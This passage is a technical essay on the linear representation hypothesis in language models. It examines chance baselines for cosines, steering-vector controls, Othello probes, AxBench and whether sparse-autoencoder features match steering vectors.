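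### Separating angle from length

The weekday results suggest that a vector's angle and length can carry different information, and adding another vector usually changes both. Some steering methods therefore rotate the model's vector towards the concept's direction and keep its length fixed, so that later layers don't receive unusually long vectors. People who use these methods still assume that a concept has a direction, but not that adding a vector is the right way to steer the model towards it.

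At the final layer, rotation has an off-target cost that follows from the 2024 definitions. Suppose λ is perpendicular to the steering direction λ_W, and let u be the unit vector along λ_W. Rotating λ by an angle θ towards u gives

λ′ = λ cos θ + ‖λ‖ u sin θ

For a separable off-target concept Z, u·γ_Z = 0, so λ′·γ_Z = cos θ (λ·γ_Z). The rotation multiplies the log-odds of every such concept by cos θ. With θ = 45°, log-odds of 3 for French against English fall to 2.12, and the probability of the French word within the pair falls from 0.95 to 0.89. Dividing λ′ by cos θ restores these log-odds to their original values, but it gives λ + ‖λ‖ u tan θ, which is ordinary additive steering.

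Addition has no such guarantee in earlier layers, so rotation could still do less damage there. But training does not fix an inner product, so a method that keeps a vector's length constant in one coordinate system will generally change it in another.

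## Whether the measured geometry is more than chance

Under the causal inner product, the vectors for unrelated concepts should be perpendicular, and in LLaMA-2 they nearly are. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of vectors are nearly perpendicular, whatever they represent. A measured angle is therefore evidence about the concepts only if it differs from the angle expected between random vectors.

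### The inner products of 27 concepts

Park and colleagues scaled the directions of their 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 to length one under the causal inner product, so the inner product of any two is a cosine. They plotted the sizes of these cosines as a heatmap. Most are close to 0, and the larger ones form blocks. The ten concepts about verbs overlap with one another, and so do the four language pairs. Capitalisation overlaps with every language pair except French⇒Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar rules for capitals, while German capitalises all nouns and English only proper nouns.

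"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" also shows the heatmap under the ordinary dot product. In LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under this measure as well, which the paper calls surprising. The direction for frequent⇒infrequent overlapped strongly with many separable concepts under the dot product, and much less under the causal inner product. English⇒French hardly overlapped with the other language pairs under the dot product. Under the causal inner product, it overlapped strongly with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, but hardly at all with German⇒Spanish. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still reflected meaning, but the dot product did not.

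A simple model reproduces the pattern for languages. Suppose the vectors for English, French, German and Spanish are E, F, G and S, which are mutually perpendicular and equally long. Then English⇒French is F − E and French⇒German is G − F. Their cosine is −1/2, because F appears in both with opposite signs. German⇒Spanish is S − G, which shares no vector with F − E, so its cosine with English⇒French is 0.

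### How close to perpendicular random directions are

The cosine between a fixed unit vector u and a random unit vector v in d dimensions averages 0 and has a typical size of 1/√d. In coordinates where u lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of v. The squares of v's d entries add up to 1, and v is equally likely to point in any direction, so each entry averages 0 and its square averages 1/d.

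LLaMA-2's vectors have 4,096 entries, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. About 95% of random pairs have a cosine within 0.031 of zero. With 27 random directions, which form 351 pairs, the largest cosine would usually be about 0.05. A heatmap of these pairs would look blank on a colour scale that runs up to 1.

The many values near zero are weak evidence for the theory. It predicts 0 for separable concepts, but chance alone would give about 0.016, and readers can't distinguish the two by colour. A large overlap between separable concepts would have been evidence against the theory.

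The causal inner product makes small overlaps even more likely. Using it amounts to taking dot products of the whitened unembedding vectors g(y), which are centred and have the identity as their covariance matrix. For two random tokens, the average squared dot product and the average squared length are then both exactly d. A typical dot product is therefore about √d in size, or 1/√d of a typical squared length. This is true of any unembedding vectors with an invertible covariance matrix, trained or untrained. Among covariance matrices with the same average squared length, the identity gives the smallest average squared dot product.

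Errors in estimating the directions have the same effect. Some of the 27 directions are estimated from only a few word pairs. If independent random error makes up half the squared length of each of two estimated directions, their measured cosine will be about half the true one.

None of this predicts the blocks, because whitening limits only the average over random tokens, and particular concepts can still overlap strongly. But the blocks could also arise because their concepts share words. For example, verb⇒third-person can be illustrated by "accepts" minus "accept", and verb⇒past by "accepted" minus "accept", so both differences subtract the vector for "accept". If the three vectors were random, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the two differences would be 1/2. Averaging over many verbs does not reduce this cosine if both concepts use the same verbs. These two concepts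 have 32 and 47 pairs, so shared verbs alone could produce a cosine of up to 0.41.

A heatmap made after shuffling the vectors among the tokens would show how much of each block comes from shared words. Shared French words may also contribute to the language block. Shared words are a less likely explanation for the overlap between capitalisation and the language pairs, since capitalisation pairs such as "always" and "Always" are two forms of one English word.

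The leave-one-out test is better evidence against chance. Word pairs aligned with a direction estimated from the other pairs, whereas a random difference would have a cosine of about 1/64 with that direction. But mismatched pairs might align too, as with things and their colours. Pairing "king" with "aunt" and "uncle" with "queen" would leave the average difference for gender, and the average projection onto it, unchanged. To show that the right partner matters, a researcher would have to compare the cosines for correct and mismatched pairs.

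### The same geometry from nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the right angles and polytopes found for hierarchical concepts come from whitening and high dimension. They expanded on a shorter 2024 post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, which introduced two sets of control words generated with ChatGPT. One set has six categories of emotion, such as joy ("mirth", "bliss") and sadness ("anguish", "melancholy"). The other has five nonsense categories, each a list of unrelated words (one begins "toaster", "penguin", "jelly").

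They ran Park and colleagues' code on these lists with the same settings. In a further control, they replaced Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones. The plots for these controls show much the same right angles and polytopes as the plots for animals. They give no cosines for the plots, so the evidence is visual.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also includes a made-up hierarchy. Six tokens, a to f, have perpendicular vectors of length one. The first three are "bleggs", and token a is a kind of blegg called a "lant". Under the rule that sets the length of each feature's vector, blegg is (a + b + c)/3 and lant is a. The dot product of blegg with lant − blegg is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, as the hierarchy theorem requires, although the categories mean nothing. The post leaves out the division by three, which makes the dot product −2, but correcting this supports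 its conclusion. Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular. For that model, the argument depends on the vectors being nearly perpendicular, with typical cosines of about 1/√2048, or 0.022.

The emotion words make a weak control. Golechha and colleagues expected joy and sadness, as opposites, to point in opposite directions, but in the theory every word without a feature has a reading of zero along that feature's vector. "Melancholy" should therefore have a reading of zero for joy, not a negative one. The opposition appears in the difference between the two vectors, the contrast sadness⇒joy, and a researcher can steer along it in either direction. Sadness is also a real subcategory of emotion, so the theorem predicts a right angle there.

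Park, the first author of the hierarchy study, replied that the plot for joy and sadness did not use a vector for joy. When he estimated both vectors from the same word lists, their cosine was 0.22, ten times the typical chance value, so by this measure the two emotions are neither perpendicular nor opposite. The cosine between sadness and the difference sadness − joy was 0.68.

The nonsense categories are a more serious problem because, in 2,048 dimensions, a linear fit can give about 100 arbitrary words the same value, just as a line can pass through any two points. Park and colleagues drew their animal polytopes with vectors fitted to the same words that appear in the plots, so clean corners there are no evidence of a shared meaning. Words left out of the fit are a better test, and on those the trained vectors did well while shuffled ones failed.

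A simplex is even weaker evidence, because any three vectors whose tips are not on one line form a triangle. Park answered that the actual prediction is that each category's tokens gather at its corner, though he said that in practice they are slightly dispersed.

### What the revised hierarchy test rules out

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revised version added controls with random parents and shuffled vectors. Lee and colleagues consider the random-parent control largely trivial, because subtracting an unrelated vector leaves a difference that points away from that vector. They are right, but their argument does not apply to the control that shuffled the vectors and drew a separate 70% sample of words for each concept.

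A calculation reproduces the cosine of about −0.2 for the shuffled vectors in that control. Suppose the shuffled vectors are random and perpendicular with squared length d, the parent category has N words, and each concept's vector is the average over its sample. The dot product of the child's average with the parent's is still d/N, as it was with complete sets. But the parent's average now covers only 0.7N words, so its squared length is d/(0.7N), or about 1.43d/N. Subtracting the parent's average from the child's therefore gives a vector whose dot product with the parent's average is −0.43d/N. The cosine between these two vectors is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.19 if it has three times as many.

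Sampling error produces a value of −0.2 when the words in a category have nothing in common. The value for the real vectors stayed near 0 because words for animals share a large component, and the sampling error is small compared with it. Chance does not explain this shared component, but it is not yet evidence for the right angle. An artificial vocabulary shows why. In it, "animal" has a random vector, "mammal" and "bird" have their own random vectors, and each word's vector is the sum of its categories' vectors plus some noise.

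| Vocabulary | Do fitted vectors pick out held-out words? | Cosine between parent and child − parent, separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Yes | Near 0 |
| Gemma-2B, vectors shuffled among tokens | No | About −0.2 |
| Artificial, with a random vector for each category | Yes, if the noise is small | Near 0 |

In the artificial vocabulary, the step from animal to mammal is nearly perpendicular to the animal vector because both are random. That vocabulary was never trained to keep off-target concepts fixed. The controls therefore rule out a vocabulary without categories as the explanation for the measured geometry, but they don't show whether the right angles come from the off-target condition or from categories placed at random in a high-dimensional space.

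In Gemma-2B, sibling categories such as mammals and birds have similar vectors, and Park and colleagues found that shuffling made siblings nearly perpendicular. Chance alone would not produce this similarity, but a random vector for "animal" shared by both siblings would. The word counts that Nava and Wyart studied are one possible source of such sharing.

Lee and colleagues describe the same difficulty in formal statistical tests. They cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who compare embeddings with a baseline made by randomly reassigning attributes such as age and occupation. Rejecting that baseline does not show that the linear hypothesis is the right alternative.

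### The missing control in steering tests

The same problem applies to the claim that a steering vector does not affect other concepts. In whitened coordinates, adding a unit vector v shifts the log-odds of tokens a and b by v·(g(a) − g(b)). If a and b are random tokens, each contributes a variance of 1, so the shift has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41 for every unit vector, including a random one.

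In Park and colleagues' three tests on Gemma-2B, the changes in the child contrasts had standard deviations of 1.14 to 1.54, about what an arbitrary vector would produce. The average changes, at most 0.38 in size, are also consistent with chance. The same unit vectors shifted their own contrasts by 5.1 to 14.4, so the average words on the two sides of those contrasts are at least that far apart. If the child categories are similarly far apart, a random unit vector would typically shift their average log-odds by 1/45 of that distance, or 0.11 to 0.32.

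The changes in the target contrasts are far larger than a random vector would cause, although Park and colleagues had fitted the vectors to the same words. The tests therefore support the claim that these vectors change their target contrasts, but they do not show that the vectors disturb other concepts less than an arbitrary vector does. That would require a spread clearly below 1.41.

The LLaMA-2 test with "king", "queen" and "King" needs the same random-vector control. At the highest strength, 0.4, a random vector of equal causal length would typically shift the log-odds of two tokens by 0.4/64 of the distance between them. For tokens as far apart as two random ones, the shift is 0.57, and it is smaller for closer tokens. It is therefore unsurprising that the log-odds of "King" against "king" stayed nearly constant. The French⇒Spanish vector behaved as a random vector would, changing the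 log-odds for gender and capitalisation only slightly.

A proper control would add many random vectors with the same causal length as the steering vector and record how much each shifts the target and off-target pairs. The off-target result would support the steering vector only if its shift were smaller than that of every random vector. Matching lengths also matters because Billa found that a vector's length predicted its effect on unrelated prompts.

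Comparing vectors at the same effect on the target tests something different. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector would typically have to be about 64 times as long as the best one to have the same effect on the odds of "queen" over "king", and its side effects would grow with its length. Almost any sensible steering vector would have smaller side effects than that. The tests of dual steering and FishBack are more demanding because they compare purpose-built vectors with each other at the same effect on the target.

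### Why training might produce shared directions

Training may explain why word pairs share a direction, if chance does not. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified model of language in which every token is a list of yes-or-no concepts. A text determines some of these concepts, which in turn determine the probabilities of the others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" establishes that the next word is about royalty, but not whether the person is male or female.

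Their first theorem assumes that the model has learned the same log-odds for gender in every text that leaves gender open, whatever the token's other concepts are. Let λ be the context embedding of such a text, and let Δ be the difference between the unembedding vectors in a gender pair. Then λ·Δ has the same value for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman". Because this holds for every such λ, the two differences have the same projection onto the subspace that these embeddings span. They can differ in directions orthogonal to that subspace.

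The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but real concepts rarely are. For example, a text about an army may not specify a person's gender, but the person is still more likely to be a man than in a text about a ballet. Jiang and colleagues consider independence too strict a condition for language, and their second theorem relies on gradient descent instead.

This theorem concerns texts that do settle gender. After a text about a woman, the probability of "king" against "queen" should be zero, so training keeps pushing their log-odds further apart. With λ₁ for texts about women and λ₀ for texts about men, the simplified loss for each pair is

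exp(−Δ·λ₁) + exp(Δ·λ₀)

For every gender pair, training favors a difference that has a large positive dot product with λ₁ and a large negative one with λ₀. Gradient descent on this kind of loss is known to approach the direction that separates the two cases by the widest margin. That direction depends only on λ₁ and λ₀, so the differences for all pairs end up parallel regardless of their starting values.

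For example, let λ₁ = (1, 1) and λ₀ = (−1, 1), and start the two differences in opposite directions. With very small steps, the loss drives the second entry towards zero while the first keeps growing. The rows compare the two pairs at the same value of the first entry, which they may reach at different times.

| First entry | "queen" − "king" | "woman" − "man" | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
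| 0 | (0, 2) | (0, −1) | 180° |
| 1 | (1, 1.10) | (1, −0.42) | 70° |
| 2 | (2, 0.47) | (2, −0.16) | 18° |
| 3 | (3, 0.18) | (3, −0.06) | 5° |

The proof keeps the context embeddings fixed, whereas real training changes them too. The model of language also assumes that each token has a definite value for every concept, which excludes neutral tokens such as "friend". Jiang and colleagues trained on simulated data from the model and found linear representations even when they chose the dependencies between concepts at random. This shows that a simple structure is enough to produce linear representations, but not that it does so in LLaMA-2.

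They also argue that gradient descent can make independent concepts nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product. That would help explain the pattern in LLaMA-2's heatmap for that dot product, but high dimension already explains much of it, and Gemma-2B does not show the same pattern.

A possible related explanation is based on how often words occur together. Nava and Wyart build word vectors whose dot products approximate log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))], which measures how much more often words i and j occur together than chance predicts. Subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" then gives a difference whose dot product with the vector for "she" is the logarithm of how many times more often "she" occurs near "queen" than near "king". If this ratio is 8, and the ratio for "woman" and "man" is also 8, both differences have a dot product of log 8 with "she". If the ratios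 also match for every other word, the two differences are the same. Nava and Wyart cite earlier work that uses this approach to derive the word arithmetic of 2013 from discrete attributes such as gender, and circles from continuous attributes such as the season of a month.

Evidence from larger models also points to word counts. Lee and colleagues report that Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as country–capital in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, and tested whether one linear map, object = W·subject + b, takes a model's vector for the subject to its vector for the object. Such maps tended to exist when the subject and object often occur together in the training data, but not when they rarely do, as with companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found that models could predict the object well for both kinds of relation, so a failure to learn the facts does not explain the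 difference. But the finding is a correlation, and a linear map is a looser requirement than a shared direction, since a constant offset between subject and object is the special case in which W is the identity matrix.

### Linear in all equivalent models or in none

Models that give the same next-token probabilities for every text can have different vectors. *All or None* proves that, under suitable conditions, many kinds of linear structure exist either in all such models or in none of them. The explanations above would matter less if linearity instead depended on which of these equivalent sets of vectors a training run happened to reach.

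Under those conditions, an invertible matrix A maps each difference δ between two word vectors in one model to Aδ in the other. Word pairs whose differences are parallel in one model therefore have parallel differences in the other.

Unlike the ordinary dot product, the causal inner product also stays the same:

(Aγ_W)ᵀ (A Cov(γ) Aᵀ)⁻¹ (Aγ_Z) = γ_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_Z

Equivalent models therefore all have the same causal heatmap, but their ordinary heatmaps can differ. This is a good reason to prefer the causal heatmap, even though whitening makes small values common.

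The theorem does not determine which of the two cases holds for a given set of probabilities. It applies equally to an untrained model, so any model with the same probabilities would share its accidental geometry. It also requires the probabilities to match exactly, and those of two separately trained models never do. Such models often show similar linear structure, which is consistent with the theorem, but explaining this would require a further result about models whose predictions are only close.

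## Whether a change in output shows that the model represents the concept

A steering vector that changes "king" to "queen" without affecting capitals may not show that the model represents gender. The simplest reason is that a vector with these effects exists in almost any model, even an untrained one.

### Some vector nearly always works

Take k pairs of tokens, and let δᵢ be the difference between the two unembedding vectors of pair i. At the last layer, adding v to λ changes the log-odds of pair i by v·δᵢ. To raise the first pair's log-odds by 1 and hold the others still, v must satisfy

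v·δ₁ = 1, v·δ₂ = 0, …, v·δₖ = 0

These are k linear equations in the d entries of v. If the differences are linearly independent, which is possible only when k is at most d, a solution always exists. This does not depend on training or on what the words mean. Even in an untrained model with random 4,096-dimensional vectors, some vector raises the probability of "penguin" relative to "toaster" while leaving the relative probabilities within 4,095 other pairs of words unchanged.

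Pairs not used to find the vector are a better test. Suppose the difference is (2, 1) for "toaster" and "penguin" and (1, 1) for "king" and "queen". Adding the vector (1, −1) raises the log-odds of "penguin" against "toaster" by 1 and does not change those of "queen" against "king". If the difference for "uncle" and "aunt" is (−1, 2), the same vector lowers the log-odds of "aunt" against "uncle" by 3. In a model with a shared gender direction, that difference would be a multiple of (1, 1), and the vector would not affect these log-odds.

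In high dimensions, the most informative pairs to leave out are those for the target concept. If the unembedding vectors are random and v is the shortest solution, any left-out pair typically moves by about 1/√(d − k + 1), which is 0.016 for k = 27 pairs and d = 4,096 dimensions. A left-out off-target pair would therefore barely move even with random vectors. If the model has a shared gender direction, however, a left-out gender pair such as "man" and "woman" should move about as much as "king" and "queen", rather than by only 0.016.

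Adding a vector at the last layer shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every text, so trying it on new texts doesn't test the shift further. At earlier layers, the shift varies between texts, so a researcher should also try the vector on texts that were not used to find it.

A more flexible search makes it even easier to get the expected change in output. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines a test that looks for the part of a network's vector that holds a variable, swaps in that part from another input, and checks whether the output changes as expected. If the search can use nonlinear maps, the test succeeds more than 80% of the time in randomly initialised models, and for one language task there are near-perfect maps even in untrained language models. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, but a linear vector still needs testing on pairs that were not used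 to find it.

### Forming a representation and using it

Lee and colleagues argue that research on the hypothesis often mixes up two claims. The formation claim, which a probe tests, is that the model turns a text into a vector from which a linear function can recover the concept. The use claim, which an intervention tests, is that the rest of the model's computation relies on that information to produce the output.

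Their Definition 4 ties both claims to a particular model M, a location l in it, a feature f and a distribution of texts D. Let h(x) be the model's vector for text x at that location, y(x) the feature's true value, and ℓ a measure of error. The model linearly represents the feature if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

E[ℓ(W h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε

where the average is over texts from D and ε is the largest acceptable error. For example, a researcher might claim that the middle layer of LLaMA-2-7B represents the gender of the person described in Wikipedia biographies, with an ε of 5%. If the best linear probe is wrong on 20% of biographies, the claim is false. Nobody can rescue it by pointing to another layer or a different notion of gender.

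The definition's condition for use applies to a feature that passes the first test. The researcher specifies an intervention on h(x), and the model uses the representation if the intervention changes the output the way a change in the feature should.

This condition must restrict the intervention. Replacing the whole vector of a French text with that of its English translation would make the output English, but we would learn nothing about how the vector encodes language. The definition also doesn't state what must stay the same. Lee and colleagues specify this with the off-target condition when they apply the definition to the work of Park and colleagues.

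Either of the two claims can be true without the other. Billa's probes recovered the answer with over 93% accuracy at early layers where steering had no effect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports the reverse for function vectors. Researchers extract these vectors from prompts containing worked examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and add them to a new prompt to make the model do the same task. Some of the vectors steered with over 90% accuracy, yet multiplying them by the unembedding vectors gave an incoherent list of tokens. In five cases, no decoder the researchers tried recovered the answer.

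Under Definition 4, these five cases cannot count as use of a linear representation of the answer, because they fail the test for formation. The study offers a more natural explanation, that the vectors encode an instruction rather than an answer, in which case the decoders tested for the wrong feature.

### The Othello probes

Researchers have tested the Othello network mentioned earlier for both formation and use. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg studied an eight-layer network that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without seeing a board. They trained probes to recover the state of each square.

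| Method | Accuracy at the earliest point tested | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Guessing the most common state of the square at that move | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

At the earliest point, the linear probe for black and white was barely better than guessing. Its accuracy later rose to 75%, but this may be largely because it could recognise empty squares, which are the same in both descriptions.

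Describing a stone as "mine" or "yours" differs from describing it as black or white by a multiplication. Let m be 1 if the stone belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The stone is black when mp = 1 and white when mp = −1. The vector (m, p) is therefore (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for black stones and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for white stones. No straight line separates the two colours, although the first entry alone separates "mine" from "yours".

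The result also depends on the dataset. If the dataset contained only positions with black to move, "black" and "mine" would be the same label, and the same linear probe would be equally accurate for both. This is why Definition 4 has to specify the distribution of texts as well as the feature.

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the directions the probe found. They added the probe's "mine" direction to the network's vector at each layer to turn an opponent's stone into the player's own. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board and counted wrong and missing moves. Over 1,000 test positions, the average fell from 2.72 errors without the edit to 0.10 with it. When the edit erased a stone instead, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

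This is a stricter test than raising "queen" against "king", because the rules of Othello determine the full list of legal moves after an edit. A vector that also flipped a second stone would usually produce errors. Language has no such rules, so researchers have to decide which other outputs should stay the same. However, the Othello count ignores changes in probability that leave the list of top moves the same.

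Late in the game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could recover the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors on average. The later layers therefore respond to the board representation, but they may not need it to find the moves.

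### Why probe weights are not a steering vector

Nanda and colleagues used the same directions to read the board and to edit it. According to Yao and colleagues' argument, using the same directions for both requires an inner product, because probe weights and steering vectors change differently when the coordinates change.

For example, suppose the first entry of a model's vector, a, measures gender and the second, b, measures language, with higher values meaning "female" and "French". We can change the coordinates from (a, b) to (a, a + b).

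| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for gender | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Probe for gender | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Probe for language | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

In the original coordinates, the gender probe and the steering vector are the same two numbers. In the new coordinates, adding the probe's weights raises the gender reading by 1 but also lowers the language reading by 1, which pushes a French text towards English. The correct steering vector, (1, 1), still changes only the gender reading.

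Two changes of coordinates show why no general conversion rule exists. Suppose a rule turns the weights (1, 0) into a steering vector (p, q). The change from (a, b) to (a, a + b) leaves these weights as they are, so the rule must still give (p, q). But the same change turns the steering vector (p, q) into (p, p + q), so p must be 0. The change from (a, b) to (a, 2b) also leaves the weights as they are and turns (0, q) into (0, 2q), so q must be 0 too. The rule can therefore give only the zero vector, which has no steering effect.

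Once we fix an inner product, we allow only changes of coordinates that preserve it, such as rotations, and each set of probe weights has a matching steering vector. But training does not fix an inner product, so the researcher has to choose one and defend the choice.

One could reply that a trained model has particular numbers, and that their geometry is a fact about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this but ask for evidence that the geometry recurs across training runs before anyone generalises from it. Using probe weights directly worked very well in the Othello edits, which were made in one network, but a large comparison of steering methods shows that it can also work badly.

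### Detection and steering in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared methods for detecting and steering hundreds of concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from the labels of features that sparse autoencoders had found in these models. Such an autoencoder, the tool with which Engels and colleagues found the weekday circles, turns a model's vector h into a list of numbers f and then rebuilds the vector from its dictionary:

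f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of f at zero. The function σ keeps the entries from being negative. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. A language model then writes a label for each feature, usually based on texts where the feature is strong.

For each concept, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write texts that contained it. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 separately on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. The table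 shows averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts alone | 0.914 | – |

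The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference of means, but its steering score was less than half as high. Choosing an autoencoder feature for its detection score greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. In this comparison, then, how well a vector detected a concept was a poor guide to how well it steered the model.

Prompting had a higher steering score than the best vector. ReFT-r1 came close at the earlier layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 0.633 against 0.698 for prompting, but it scored much lower than prompting in the larger model. A prompt also changes the output without identifying any direction in the model, which is a further reason not to treat the size of a change in output as a measure of representation.

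The detection scores are weaker evidence of formation than they seem. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 without using the model's vectors, so much of the task may be spotting telltale words. The steering score measures off-target change only roughly, so a response could still get the highest score if the vector also turned the women in a story into men.

### Whether steering vectors match autoencoder features

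Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, uses autoencoder features to test the hypothesis directly. Shukla reasons that if a steering vector encodes a concept, breaking it down into features should reveal the feature for that concept. Shukla tried this with 950 concepts from AxBench and a set of security topics, using four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The right feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of the concepts. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

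If the autoencoder has about 16,000 features, as in AxBench, 20 random features would include the right one for about one of the 950 concepts. A rate of 0.4% is about four concepts. By a rough calculation, four or more would match by chance about 3% of the time, so chance could explain that rate in the best of 20 combinations.

Two of Shukla's other findings suggest what the vectors contain instead. Some methods produced vectors that lined up with autoencoder features, but mostly with features for formatting and syntax. The vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour and were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. The counting argument makes this second finding less surprising, because a great many vectors raise the probability of any given target and training only has to find one.

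The conclusion depends on whether autoencoder features are a good standard, and Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) give a reason to doubt that they are in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*. In the same Gemma model, they put a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and a vector of zeros separately through an autoencoder. Four of the five strongest features were the same, and the strongest had values of 95.04 and 89.06 in the two cases. Steering vectors are much shorter than the vectors an autoencoder is trained on, so the encoder's bias term, b_enc, largely determines the result.

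Lengthening the steering vector doesn't solve the problem. A model's vectors share a large component whatever the text, and b_enc compensates for it, but the steering vector lacks this component because it is made by subtracting one group of vectors from another. Another error occurs because the autoencoder can't give features negative values. Of the features active on either group of training prompts, 51.2% were stronger on prompts without the desired behaviour. The steering vector should reduce these features, but the autoencoder can only set them to zero. Mayne and colleagues suggest breaking down the two groups of vectors separately and subtracting the results.

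These errors could push the right feature out of the top 20 in any test that runs steering vectors through the encoder. They don't explain the near-perpendicular vectors, because measuring an angle to a feature's direction doesn't involve the encoder. But the angle depends on the choice of inner product, and nearly all pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are close to perpendicular.

The features themselves may also be poor. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them. On real models, versions with partly random features did about as well as fully trained ones on standard measures, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

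Bad labels could explain the failures on the AxBench concepts, but missing features can't, because the concepts came from features that the autoencoders contain. In AxBench, the feature with the concept's label had a detection score of 0.695, while the best feature chosen from labelled examples reached 0.917. The label therefore often belongs to a feature that is not the best match for the concept. Wu and colleagues say that the labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract ideas. Even a feature with a good label may not give a useful direction. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 autoencoders and found only a weak rank correlation (about 0.3) between how interpretable their features were and how well they steered.

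Shukla's result is therefore good evidence against treating a successful steering vector as a copy of an autoencoder feature, but much weaker evidence that steering vectors fail to represent their concepts.

### What the off-target condition can settle

The off-target condition answers the objection about coordinates. It requires v·δ = 0 for every off-target pair, and the product of a steering vector and a word difference is the same in all coordinate systems. With enough off-target concepts, the condition determines the steering direction without an inner product. If the list is short, many directions satisfy the condition, and choosing among them again requires an inner product or some other rule.

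The condition can also expose vectors that carry formatting along with the concept, if the researcher includes formatting among the off-target concepts. The counting argument still applies, because a d-dimensional vector can satisfy any list of up to d independent constraints. Only tests on held-out pairs can show that the vector has captured something general.

*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a subspace that seemed to encode whether a sum was correct, because changing it turned three models' wrong answers into right ones. But on new examples, a probe of this subspace recovered the correct answer no better than chance and the model's own answer perfectly. The subspace encoded which answer the model was more likely to give. Both explanations predict a change in the same answer words, so an off-target condition on other words can't tell them apart.

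Testing a vector on other texts can sometimes help show whether a change in output reflects the concept. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tests vectors meant to repair a model's reasoning about one kind of rule on rules the model already handles well. The vectors often pushed the model towards one answer regardless of the text. This check requires behaviour on other texts to stay the same, whereas Park and colleagues' condition requires other concepts to stay the same within one text.

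A vector can also pass the test on every text of one format and still be specific to that format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* compares function vectors taken from open-ended and multiple-choice questions about the same concept. Vectors from both formats change the model's output, but the two formats' vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other. If each counts as a direction for the concept, the concept has at least two directions, and a claim about the concept's direction has to state the format, as Definition 4 would require.

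Most importantly, the off-target condition at the last layer doesn't test whether the model forms a representation of the concept from the context. A model could compute the same context embedding λ after "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", so that λ contained no information about the monarch's gender. The differences between its unembedding vectors for male and female words could still be perfectly parallel. Adding the vector λ_W to λ would then raise the log-odds of female words without changing those of any separable concept, so the model would pass every steering test.

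To rule this out, a researcher has to compare the vectors of texts that differ in the concept. Park and colleagues did this for French⇒Spanish, using Wikipedia passages, but their plots of successful steering were for gender and capitalisation. The evidence would be stronger if researchers tested, for the same concept, both whether the model forms the representation and whether it uses it, with left-out pairs in both tests.
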